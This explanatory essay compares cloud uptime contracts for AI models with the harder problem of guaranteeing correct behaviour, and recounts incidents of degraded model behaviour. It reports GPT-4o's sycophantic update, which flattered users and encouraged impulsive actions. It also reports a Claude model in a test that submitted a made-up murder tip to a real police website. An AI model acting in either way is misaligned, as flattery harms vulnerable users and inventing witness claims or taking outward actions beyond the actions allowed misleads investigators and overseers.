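# Uptime guarantees and the behavioural reliability of AI models

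## Availability, error budgets and behavioural failure

Companies that run large AI models usually rent them out over the internet. A customer's program sends a request to the provider's servers, and a model running there produces a reply. The reply may never arrive, because a server has crashed or is overloaded, or it may arrive on time but be wrong. Cloud providers promise in their contracts that replies will arrive, and they credit customers' bills when too many do not, but they do not promise that the replies will be right or harmless.

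Availability, or uptime, is the share of time or requests for which a service responds without a technical error. Behavioural reliability is the probability that a system behaves as required over stated future use. Engineers know how to set availability targets, measure whether services meet them and write them into contracts. Their methods show what a similar promise about behaviour would need.

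### Indicators, objectives, agreements and budgets

Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of the company's book *Site Reliability Engineering*, distinguishes three terms that people often confuse. A service level indicator is a measurement that engineers use to judge a service. Google's *Implementing SLOs*, from a companion workbook, recommends writing it as good events divided by all events, so that 0% means nothing works and 100% means nothing is broken. A service level objective is a target value for the indicator over a stated period, such as 99.9% over 30 days. A service level agreement (SLA) is a contract that attaches a remedy, usually a credit, to missing a service level. Google suggests telling an objective from an agreement by asking what happens when the service misses the target. If there is no explicit consequence, it is an objective. Google Search, for example, has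 no agreement with the public, although an outage still costs Google advertising revenue.

The objective should always be below 100%. Spare parts sometimes fail at the same time as the parts they back up. Google's *Embracing Risk* estimates that users' own internet connections lose between 0.01% and 1% of requests, so users cannot notice improvements that take a service's failure rate far below that level. Most outages also follow a software change, so a team allowed no failures could never update anything. The error budget is the amount of failure the objective permits, which equals 100% minus the objective.

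A service with an objective of 99.9% availability over 30 days may be down for 0.1% of that time, or 43.2 of 43,200 minutes. If the objective is measured in requests, 1,000 in every million may fail. Each additional nine divides this error budget by ten, so 99.99% allows 4.32 minutes of downtime, or 100 failed requests per million.

Availability measured by time can differ from availability measured by requests. An outage at four in the morning usually causes far fewer requests to fail than one of the same length at noon. Google's *Availability Table* describes the share of failed operations as the better measure when load varies over the day or when only some copies of a service may be down. Google counts requests for its own services because they run all over the world and are nearly always up somewhere.

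In the practice that Google describes, product managers set the objective, the monitoring system measures the result, and developers may release new versions as long as some of the error budget remains. If the budget allows 1,000 failed requests out of a million, an outage that fails 500 uses half of it. Once the budget is used up, the team pauses releases and works on testing and resilience. This settles a long-standing conflict between developers, who want to release new versions, and the engineers responsible for uptime, because both sides accept the budget.

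### Why availability is easy to promise

They accept it partly because a failed request carries a signal. A web server attaches a numeric status code to each reply, and codes from 500 to 599 mean that the server failed. The worked example in *Implementing SLOs* counts replies with those codes against the objective and all other replies as successes.

Counting also takes little extra work. The load balancer, the machine that spreads incoming requests over the servers, already handles every request and status code, so engineers can count all the traffic and don't have to worry about whether a sample is representative.

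The count also requires no judgement, so a provider and a customer who read the same log will arrive at the same total. This matters once money depends on the total, and Google warns that any agreement without an objective measure will lead to disputes.

Finally, a retry or a spare server often fixes the failure. Suppose that one server is down 1% of the time and that a second fails independently of it. Both are down together 0.01% of the time, so the second server adds two nines of availability. This calculation assumes independence, which does not always hold. *RTP-LLM* (2026), which describes the software Alibaba uses to serve its language models, reports an overload that followed when a control component accepted work without any limit. Extra requests then slow down the ones already running, so the paper treats limits on admission as part of reliability, alongside spare capacity. Even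 in this case the fix is mechanical, because the system turns some requests away and serves the rest.

Google tracks unplanned downtime partly because it is a convenient measure to use across many systems. A service failure can cause harm, lost trust, lost revenue or bad press, and Google concedes that some of these are very hard to measure. Google also says that every system should care about correctness, but that it is "usually not an SRE responsibility to meet" (SRE stands for site reliability engineering), since it often depends more on the data in a system than on the infrastructure.

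### A wrong refund rule

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules. A shop's refund program might contain a line that approves a refund if the purchase is no more than 30 days old, and anyone who doubts the program can read that line. A learned system is software that gets its behaviour from training on data, so no written rule states what it does on each input. A language model, for example, consists of billions of numbers, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well, and nobody can find the refund period by reading them. The model builds a reply piece by piece, usually with some randomness in the choice of each piece, so the same question may get different replies. A harmless change of wording can also change the reply.

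Suppose the shop puts such a model on its website, and a customer asks how long she has to return a coat. The model's reply gives her 90 days, but the shop's policy allows 30. This is a behavioural failure, meaning a response that arrives normally but is wrong, harmful or outside what was asked. The server still returns a success code, so the reply counts as a good event in the availability figures.

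Ordinary software also fails in this way. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) discusses major outages in which no single component fails. Its first example is a day in 2019 when people searching Google Maps for places in Japan mostly could not find them. The problem is more central for learned systems, because the content of the reply is the product. Barman (2024), in *Building Long Term Reliability in Machine learning Models via Service level objectives*, notes that serving a model is the part closest to general software, and that measures of serving and training do not capture whether the model is useful to the business.

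Behavioural failures produce no error signal. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* distinguishes explicit failures, which carry an error code, from implicit ones, such as a success code "coupled with the wrong content". A load balancer catches most explicit failures, but only an end-to-end test can reveal wrong content. In practice, technical failures do not always carry the right code either. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of hosted models from many providers, lists incorrect status codes, empty error messages and errors buried in a normal-looking stream among interface failures. A provider can repair these defects in the serving software by sending the proper code, but no such code exists for a wrong refund period because the server has not registered a mistake.

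Counting becomes expensive for the same reason. Google describes two ways to measure correctness. Engineers can run cases with known answers and count how many come out right, or they can check a sample of outputs against answers computed by a separate, probably more expensive method. The shop could write 200 refund questions and check the replies every night. That would show how the model does on those 200 questions, but the shop would still have to argue that customers ask similar ones. It could also have a person or a second model read every conversation, but the cost would grow with the traffic.

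The 90-day reply is easy to judge because the shop's policy says 30 days. It is harder to judge a reply that gives the 30 days correctly but omits the exception for sale items, or one that says "about a month". A grader, which may be a person, a rule or a model, has to decide whether these replies count as failures, and the grader can also be wrong. The shop and the model's provider might disagree in good faith about the same transcript.

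An error budget treats failed requests as roughly interchangeable, although some failures are much worse than others. Google gives the example of a contacts app that sometimes fails to show profile pictures and sometimes shows one user's private contacts to another. Google considers it appropriate to take the whole service offline while repairing the second fault, giving up availability to stop a behavioural failure. Similarly, a budget of 1,000 bad replies in a million is of little use without an estimate of how bad those replies are.

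### Why a spare copy repeats the mistake

Retrying is also no longer an easy fix, which is less obvious but which researchers have measured. A retry needs a trigger, and a wrong reply with a success code doesn't provide one. Even if the shop asks every question several times as a precaution, each copy of the model contains the same numbers and so has the same tendencies. The copies differ only in the random choices made while generating a reply.

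Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, asked how often two wrong answers from one model coincide. If a model gives *n* wrong answers to a question, and *nₐ* of them are the particular answer *a*, the probability that two wrong answers picked at random are the same is

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

If six replies about the coat are wrong, four saying 90 days and two saying 60, the chance that two of them chosen at random match is C = (4·3 + 2·1)/(6·5), or about 0.47. Althoubi sampled eight answers from each model to each of 1,171 benchmark problems. Two of the models, from the Qwen3 family, can run with or without written reasoning before the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options, the smaller Qwen3 model repeated a wrong answer with probability 0.65 without reasoning and 0.77 with it. Choosing at random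 among the three wrong options would give 0.33. On open-ended mathematics problems, where the number of possible wrong answers is unlimited, the probability was 0.38 without reasoning and 0.51 with it. The average rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons, although the uncertainty in each was wide.

Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which the models got fewer than half their answers right, by a factor of about 2.7. Asking again does help somewhat. On the mathematics set, taking the most common of eight answers cut the error rate by about a quarter compared with a single answer. Adding a second server cuts downtime from crashes by a much larger fraction.

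Asking a model the same question again does not help with a mistake that it makes every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, drew 15 further answers to each question that a model had got wrong, and called the error self-consistent if all of them had the same meaning as the original. On science and trivia questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied from sample to sample, but their self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Detectors that treat disagreement between samples as a warning sign performed at about chance level or worse on self-consistent errors, which is unsurprising because the samples agree in meaning.

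A backup model from a different maker may be less likely to repeat the first model's errors, but the evidence is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. Two closely related Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance, and more accurate models agreed more in their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. However, Tan and colleagues found that a larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where a Qwen model made a self-consistent error.

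These figures conflict less than they seem to. The 87% covers only models that have already failed, while the 9.6% is a share of all the questions that one model failed, including those the other answered correctly. When one model fails, another often succeeds. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the Colombian questions, but it is hard to know which one to believe. When a server crashes, the system can detect which machine is still running, but two models that disagree about a refund period both appear to be working normally. Using a second model as a checker helps only partly. Tan and colleagues improved the detection of self-consistent errors by adding evidence from another model's internal state, but many errors still went undetected.

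### Three kinds of guarantee

Failures like the wrong refund rule are primarily failures of reliability, rather than safety or security. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) uses "reliability" to mean whether a system keeps providing the required service under stated conditions. Safety is freedom from intolerable harm, and security is the protection of systems and assets against threats, including deliberate attacks. A model that often misspells customers' names is unreliable without being dangerous, while a reply that gives a lethal dose is a safety matter however rarely it happens.

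The word "guarantee" can also mislead. A contractual guarantee doesn't make an outage impossible; it promises a remedy, such as an uptime credit, if one occurs. A provider could sign one without knowing its own failure rate, though that would be rash. Providers know their failure rate for availability because they can count failures across all past traffic. A provider that made a similar promise about a model's answers to refund questions would have to rely on samples and on someone's grading of them.

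A statistical guarantee is a bound on the failure rate, inferred from a sample. In the simplest version, described by Zhao, testers draw requests independently from the mix that the system will meet in use (its operational profile), keep the configuration fixed and assume that the grader makes no mistakes. The share of test requests that fail is an estimate of the probability of failure, and a confidence interval shows how uncertain that estimate is. The estimate may no longer apply if customers start asking different questions or the provider updates the model.

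A provable guarantee is a bound that follows from how the system is built. Suppose the shop's assistant can only display one of twenty paragraphs that the shop's lawyers have approved, and none of them mentions 90 days. If the code enforcing this restriction is correct, the shop can know without testing any questions that the assistant will never state a 90-day refund rule. The proof covers only that property, so the model may still pick the paragraph on exchanges for a customer who asked about refunds.

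## What two cloud contracts for AI models promise

Amazon and Google both sell access to language models under contracts that guarantee uptime. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells it through Bedrock, which gives customers' programs access to models from several companies. Google's cloud business sells access to Gemini, Google's own family of models. Most of the text in both contracts covers what counts as a failure, who has to prove it and how little the provider then owes.

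### How the two contracts measure uptime

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023) defines an error as any request that returns a 500 error code. AWS divides the month into five-minute intervals, calculates the percentage of the customer's requests in each interval that did not end in an error, and averages those percentages to get the month's uptime. An interval with no requests counts as 100%. If uptime falls below 99.9%, the customer can claim a credit, although AWS commits only to "commercially reasonable efforts" to reach that figure.

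Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Online Inference Service Level Agreement (SLA)*, last modified in May 2026, sets a lower uptime target of 99.5% and calculates uptime differently. It counts all codes from 500 to 599 as errors, whereas AWS's agreement, read literally, counts only code 500. But Google Cloud counts a minute as downtime only if more than 5% of valid requests fail for at least five minutes in a row. Uptime is the share of the month's minutes that were not downtime.

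The credits are percentages of the customer's monthly bill for the service:

| Monthly uptime | Credit from AWS | Credit from Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% or more | none | none |
| 99.5% to just under 99.9% | 10% | none |
| 99.0% to just under 99.5% | 10% | 10% |
| 95.0% to just under 99.0% | 25% | 25% |
| Below 95.0% | 100% | 50% |

The formula can matter more than the target. Suppose that 4.9% of a customer's requests fail with code 500, evenly throughout the month. Every five-minute interval on Bedrock then has an availability of 95.1%, so the monthly average is also 95.1% and the customer can claim a quarter of the bill as credit. Google counts a minute as downtime only if more than 5% of requests fail, so its formula gives an uptime of 100% and the customer gets nothing. If the error rate were 5.1%, Google would count every minute as downtime, giving an uptime of 0%, and would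 credit half the bill, while AWS would credit all of it.

Google ignores downtime that lasts less than five minutes when it calculates Gemini's uptime, so a service that went down completely for four minutes in every hour would still have 100% uptime. With the same outages, AWS's averaging method would give an uptime of about 93.3% if requests arrived evenly.

AWS's formula favours AWS in a different way, by counting idle time as perfect uptime. If a shop sent requests for only one hour a day and every request failed for a month, the 23 idle hours of each day would bring its uptime to 95.8%, and it could claim a 25% credit.

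### Exclusions and the only remedy

Both providers exclude failures that they attribute to somebody else. AWS excludes problems beyond its reasonable control, problems with the customer's equipment or settings, and problems caused by the customer not following AWS's guidelines. Google excludes errors caused by usage quotas or by a customer's program ending a request too early. It also excludes features not yet in general release and requests in which the model uses Google Search.

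More surprisingly, AWS's guarantee does not apply to unavailability "caused by underlying software that leads to repeated model crashes or an inoperable model". If a model crashed whenever it received a request, the resulting error codes would normally lower the uptime figure, but this clause lets AWS leave them out if the underlying software caused them. The contract does not specify whose software this covers. The clause makes some sense for a company that hosts other companies' models, but it means that even the narrow promise of a reply does not cover some failures where the model itself is at fault.

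The customer has to ask for the credit. AWS requires a support case with the words "SLA Credit Request" in the subject line, a list of every five-minute interval below 100% availability, and logs of the errors. Google requires log files within 30 days of the customer becoming eligible. In both contracts, the credit goes towards future bills and is the customer's sole remedy for missed uptime, even if the customer lost sales during the outage.

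Google also makes a promise about speed to customers who reserve capacity in advance. Speed, like uptime, can be measured with just a clock and a counter. The promise covers three models of the older Gemini 2.5 generation, with targets set in tokens per second. Tokens are the pieces of words in which a model produces text. The target for Gemini 2.5 Pro is at least 60 tokens per second. Google takes the median speed in each five-minute interval and promises that 99% of intervals will meet the target. Only replies with a success code and more than 75 tokens count.

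### Wrong answers at 100% uptime

Suppose the shop with the 30-day refund policy sends one of these services a million refund questions in a month, and the model answers "90 days" every time. Each reply arrives with a success code. Availability under Bedrock's contract is 100% in every interval, and so is the monthly average. The error rate under Google's contract is zero, so there is no downtime. The shop owes the full price and can't claim a credit under either contract.

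If these contracts counted harmful outputs instead of error codes, a 99.9% target would permit 1,000 harmful outputs in every million, and Google's 99.5% target would permit 5,000. Uptime targets can be this loose because most failed requests do little damage, whereas a reply that recommends a lethal dose can do serious harm.

The credits would also be out of proportion to the harm. If the shop's bill for the million requests were $2,000 and 1% of the replies were harmful, the credit on AWS's scale would be 10%, or $200, which is two cents for each of the 10,000 harmful replies. A credit based on the price of the service is tolerable compensation for not receiving it, but the damage a reply can cause is unrelated to its price.

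Some companies build their own products on these models. One is commercetools, which sells software for online shops and offers AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks. Its *Standard Service Level Agreement for AI Agents* sets a minimum availability of 99.0% and states that availability "does not cover output correctness, task success, or latency". The agreement excludes the effects of other companies' models, including "the accuracy, completeness or determinism of their outputs" (determinism means giving the same output for the same input). It also excludes faults and disruptions at the model's provider, so an outage there need not count against commercetools. The document lists no credit for a missed target, so by Google's test of asking what happens after a miss, it is closer to an objective than to an agreement, unless the customer's main contract adds a remedy.

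In one respect commercetools promises more than AWS or Google, because it counts a reply as successful only if the reply also conforms to a schema, a template for the form of the data. If the schema requires a whole number of days in the refund field, "about a month" fails and 90 passes. A program can check this on every reply without human judgement, which is presumably why the contract could include it.

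### Disclaimers of accuracy

AWS and Google leave correctness out of their uptime formulas. The companies that make models address it in their general terms, but decline to promise it. In its *Commercial Terms of Service*, which apply to businesses that build on its models, Anthropic disclaims any warranty that outputs are accurate, complete or error-free. It also declines to promise uninterrupted use, so a customer on these terms alone has no uptime guarantee. Customers must judge whether an output suits their purpose and tell their own users not to rely on factual claims without checking them.

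That duty is awkward for the shop, which put an assistant on its website so that customers could find out the refund period without reading the policy. If they have to check the assistant's answer against the policy, they might as well just read the policy.

OpenAI has taken a similar position. The May 2025 version of its business agreement made customers solely responsible for evaluating the accuracy of outputs. A newer version took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which date from November, contain warnings for particular products. Clinicians should always verify the answers they get from ChatGPT for Healthcare. Output from the financial tools may be "inaccurate, delayed, or outdated". Users are responsible for what OpenAI's agents do on their behalf, including any purchases.

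Consumers are promised even less. In its terms for the consumer version of its AI assistant, Copilot, Microsoft (2025) described the product as "for entertainment purposes only" and told people not to rely on it for important advice. Microsoft has since confirmed that this wording needs updating, according to ITPro's *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms claiming chatbot is for entertainment purposes*. The rest of the disclaimer is ordinary, though this line drew some ridicule. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) include a warning that outputs may contain material errors even when their detail makes them look accurate. The terms also cap Anthropic's total liability at $100 or six months of the customer's payments, whichever is greater.

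Courts may or may not enforce such disclaimers. The Air Canada case is relevant because the company tried to avoid responsibility for its own chatbot.

### What providers do promise about outputs

Providers do accept one large risk from what their models write. If someone sues a business customer because a model's output infringes intellectual property, such as a copyright, Anthropic will defend the customer and pay what the court awards. This promise is called an indemnity. OpenAI offers one too, and by the end of 2023 so did Microsoft, Adobe, Shutterstock, IBM and Google, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. Anthropic normally limits its liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, but this limit does not apply to the indemnity.

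Like an uptime credit, the indemnity is only a remedy, and Anthropic disclaims any implied warranty of non-infringement in the same document. Anthropic can offer the indemnity because of several features of the event that triggers payment.

Most importantly, a third party decides whether the event has happened. Anthropic pays when a court grants a judgment or when the parties reach a settlement that Anthropic has approved, so Anthropic and its customer never have to agree on whether a paragraph was too close to someone's novel. The law already provides a standard for infringement and courts to apply it. Most infringing outputs probably never lead to a lawsuit, so there are far fewer events than failures.

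Providers also exclude cases they think customers cause. Anthropic does not cover claims that arise from the customer's own inputs, from changes the customer made to an output, or from uses the customer should have known were infringing. OpenAI does not pay if the customer switched off or ignored its filters and safety features. Azure OpenAI lets businesses configure the safety systems themselves, and Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* limits protection to customers who have put in place every measure the documentation requires. These conditions can remove much of the protection that the headline promise offers. Directions on Microsoft (2025), an independent analyst firm, judged that few customers would meet Microsoft's conditions.

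A business customer that uses a model to write an advertisement might therefore be protected if the text copies a rival's slogan from a copyrighted work, but not if it gives the wrong price for the product. Microsoft does not offer this protection to users of consumer Copilot, and told them it could not promise that responses would not infringe someone's rights.

Many providers also let a customer request a particular dated version of a model, so that an update does not change the assistant's behaviour overnight. This practice, called version pinning, is easy to deliver because the provider stores the model's numbers in files and decides which files to load. A program can check in moments whether two files are identical. With pinning, last month's test results still describe this month's model, as long as customers' questions and the surrounding software also stay much the same. Pinning doesn't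 make any reply correct, and a pinned model that wrongly offers 90-day refunds will continue to do so.

But pinned versions do not last forever. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI Platform Service Level Agreement (SLA)*, which covers its broader set of tools for building and running models, excludes errors that result from using a model beyond its recommended lifespan. In its 2025 agreement, OpenAI kept the right to update its services. If an update materially reduced their functionality, OpenAI would notify the customer, who could then leave. OpenAI also warranted that the services would conform to their documentation in all material respects, but it writes that documentation itself, and in the next clause it declined to guarantee that content would be accurate.

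### How far the providers' case holds

Providers have a reasonable defence of these terms, though some parts of it are stronger than others. They don't write the customer's prompts, don't know what the customer will do with the replies, and have no agreed standard for a correct reply.

The customer controls much of what goes into the model. If the shop's instructions include an outdated policy that allows 90 days, the shop is at fault when the model repeats it. Uptime contracts handle the same problem with exclusions. Google counts only valid requests, and AWS leaves out failures that follow from a customer's settings. The copyright indemnities also use exclusions, since a prompt can lead a model to copy a novel just as it can lead to a wrong answer. A lack of control over prompts is therefore a reason to limit a promise about accuracy rather than omit it, although the exclusions would be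 harder to write because software can recognise a malformed request more easily than a misleading one.

The argument that providers don't know how their models' answers will be used is weaker, because it justifies a cap on the remedy but doesn't explain why there is no remedy. A wrong date might do no harm in a pub quiz and great harm in a legal filing, and the provider charges the same for both. But AWS doesn't know what an outage will cost its customers either, so it ties the credit to the bill. Its exposure is then the same whether the customer runs a hospital or a hobby site. A model provider could cap a credit for wrong answers in the same way. The credit would be small compared with the harm in serious cases, but the provider could afford it.

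The lack of a standard for correct output is the strongest of the three points, at least for a general-purpose model. Nobody can specify in advance what would make a poem, a legal summary and travel advice correct, and a contract that promised "accurate outputs" without defining them would lead to a dispute over every disappointing reply. Copyright law provides a standard for infringement, and error codes provide one for uptime, but nothing does so for most of what people ask a model.

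But the shop does have a standard for refund periods, because it wrote the policy. It could give the provider that policy, a pinned model version, a fixed set of instructions and a method for sampling and grading real questions. That would remove the provider's main objections. The provider would still need to know how often its model gets refund questions wrong before it could set a price. It would also be taking on a different risk from that of a crashed server, because a flaw in one model version can affect every customer using it. The general terms contain no such arrangement, although some insurers now sell cover against a model missing an agreed level of accuracy.

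Providers also choose the training data, decide when to retire a version, and can examine the model's internals, whereas a customer who rents the model can only send questions and read the replies. Yet the providers' terms make the customer responsible for evaluating outputs. That is fair for errors that depend on the shop's own policy, which the provider has never seen. It is harder to defend when the model wrongly answers a simple question about a public fact, because the customer supplied nothing that could have caused the mistake.

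## Incidents in which the service was up and the behaviour was wrong

The providers' terms leave customers to check a model's answers, but customers can rarely tell why the answers have got worse, and at first the provider often can't either. In four incidents between April 2025 and July 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic kept responding but flattered users, wrote worse code or, in one case, sent the police a made-up tip about a murder.

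A behavioural fault can arise in the model, in the software that serves it or in the product built around it. The model is the set of numbers that training produced. The serving software loads those numbers onto chips, sends each request to a server and picks the pieces of text that make up the reply. The product, such as a chat website or a coding tool, adds instructions, settings and a record of the conversation. A fault in the serving software or the product can make a good model give bad replies, and the user can't tell from the reply where the fault is.

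### Serving faults in Claude, August and September 2025

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had got worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the three separate bugs that the company eventually found in its serving software.

Starting on August 5, a bug sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for inputs of up to a million tokens, and those requests got worse answers. The share was small until August 29, when a routine change to load balancing sent many more short requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to *A postmortem of three recent issues*. For customers who used Claude through Google Cloud, it affected fewer than four in a million requests over about three weeks.

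The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes another bug, in which a wrong setting on some servers put odd characters or broken code into replies. Anthropic reversed the setting on September 2.

The remaining bug was in a compiler, a program that translates engineers' code into instructions for a chip. At each step of a reply, a language model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The serving software then chooses from the most probable tokens, which Anthropic used an approximate method to find. On Google's chips, the compiler mistranslated this method, so the software chose poor tokens more often than it should have. Suppose a shop's AI assistant is about to state the refund period, and the model gives the correct number, "30", a probability of 95%. If the faulty step drops "30" from the candidates, the customer will see a different number.

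Anthropic dated the compiler bug from August 26 to September 5 in its status report, *Model output quality* (2025). It said the bug affected "some" requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 but gave no percentage. It later added an older model, Opus 3, to the affected models, with a fix on September 12, according to a timeline on the developer site FAUN.dev. The routing fix reached Anthropic's own service on September 4 and Amazon's Bedrock on September 18.

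Users noticed the problem first. Anthropic found the early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. It began investigating only in late August, about three weeks after the routing bug appeared, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. According to The Decoder, Anthropic also admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

Complaints are a weak signal. Suppose, for illustration, that users complain about 1% of normal replies and 10% of replies that a bug has made worse. If the bug affects 1% of requests, complaints rise from 1% to 1.09% of all replies, which is easy to miss among an ordinary week's fluctuations. If it affects 16% of requests, complaints rise to 2.44%, and somebody will probably investigate.

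An error budget would have been stricter if Anthropic had counted every misrouted request as a failure. An objective of 99.9% over 30 days allows 43.2 minutes of failure. Assuming even traffic, the worst hour would have used 9.6 of those minutes, and four and a half such hours would have used them all. But this count would overstate the damage, because a misrouted request can still get a good answer. Someone would have to grade the replies to find out how many did.

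Anthropic fixed the bugs and thanked users for their detailed reports, but its status report offered no refund or credit. Version pinning wouldn't have helped, because a customer who asked for a particular dated version of Sonnet 4 got that version, but from the wrong servers.

### Changes to Claude Code, March and April 2026

Claude Code is a tool in which Claude reads, edits and runs a programmer's code. In spring 2026, its users reported that it had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product. The serving software was working normally, and businesses that sent requests directly to the models saw no change.

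On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default "effort" setting, which controls how long the model reasons before it acts, from high to medium. At high effort, Claude sometimes took so long that the screen seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests had correctly shown that medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks, but the company misjudged how much its users would mind, and it reversed the change on April 7. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic had made its changes to Claude Code "quietly", which is a little unfair in this case because the company had explained the change in a message inside the tool.

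The March 26 change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can use it when deciding what to do next. Anthropic wanted to delete old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour away, to make resuming the session quicker and cheaper. The bug caused the software to delete it again at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude went on editing code with less and less record of why it had made its earlier edits, and users complained that it was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools.

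This bug got past several human and automated code reviews, as well as unit tests and end-to-end tests. Anthropic's own staff used the tool every day without catching it. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, one by hiding it in most sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on April 10. It later had two of its models review the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 didn't.

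On April 16, Anthropic added two sentences to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a product sends to the model with each request. They told Claude to keep text between tool calls to 25 words, and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

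A drop of 3% is easy to miss. If it means three percentage points, and the model normally solves 80% of the test tasks, engineers would need to run about 1,500 tasks with each version of the prompt before the drop was twice its standard error (the typical size of a difference due to chance). Using the same tasks for both prompts would reduce that number somewhat. If 3% of requests had returned error codes, engineers would have seen it in the error log on the first day.

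Anthropic did not publish what share of traffic each change affected. The lower effort setting must have reached a large share of users, because most kept the default. The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, general decline.

As a remedy, Anthropic reset usage limits for all subscribers on April 23. These limits cap how much a subscriber can use Claude in a given period, so the reset was worth most to people who had nearly reached theirs. It was well suited to one side effect of the March 26 bug. Deleting the reasoning also stopped Claude Code from reusing stored copies of the conversation, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their limits faster than expected. But a programmer who had spent a week undoing bad edits got the same reset as one who had noticed nothing. The reset was also Anthropic's choice, whereas customers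 can claim an uptime credit.

### OpenAI's flattering update, April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT assistant, introduced a fault in the model itself. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be a safety problem for people who relied on ChatGPT emotionally or were struggling with their mental health.

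The cause was in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes replies, reward signals score them, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI combines several reward signals with different weights. For this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial when tested separately, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

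Suppose the main signal gives a candid reply 0.9 and a flattering one 0.7, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.8. If only the main signal counts, the candid reply scores higher. If users' ratings make up 40% of the score, the candid reply gets 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70 and the flattering one gets 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.74. Training then pushes the model towards flattery without anyone having asked for it.

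OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good. The company ran the model on sets of prepared questions and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. Those users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't specifically report sycophancy, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI released the model because of the favourable results, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

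The A/B test relied on users' approval, which is a poor measure of whether a model flatters them too much, because people tend to enjoy flattery. This was a deeper problem than the test's size. Testing the update on ten times as many users would have measured approval more precisely without showing whether the model was too flattering. Error codes don't have this weakness, because pleasing users doesn't reduce a server's count of failed requests.

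The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone using GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Friday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, although they didn't all use it that weekend. By Sunday, staff monitoring early usage and user feedback could see a problem. They changed the system prompt that night to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

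OpenAI restored the old model and gave users an unusually frank explanation. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) compared the explanation to a good outage postmortem, except that the fault was a "personality bug". OpenAI also promised to let concerns about behaviour block future releases even when the measurements look good. It did not mention compensation, and it is hard to know what would have been appropriate for someone who had followed bad advice about a relationship or a medicine.

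### A false murder tip, July 2026

Shortly before midnight on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it might have information about the case and added, "I recall seeing someone matching the description". The page contained no description of a suspect. The model left the name and contact fields blank.

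Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid submitting forms. A false police tip is arguably destructive, since it can mislead detectives and waste their time, but a program can't check whether something is destructive the way it can check for a purchase. Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic's view that the model was probably just producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone. That may well be true, but the police would have received the same false statement either way. The fault was partly in the model, which made up a witness, and partly in the test, which let the model send what it wrote to a real website.

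The incident involved a single form, so its share of traffic means little. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) mentions another case where a Claude model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

The police website marked the tip as spam and didn't forward it to investigators. Nobody noticed it until September 28, when Anthropic found it in its test logs, 72 days after the model had sent it, as Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports. Anthropic told the police on October 7 or 8 (accounts differ) and published its findings on October 9. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

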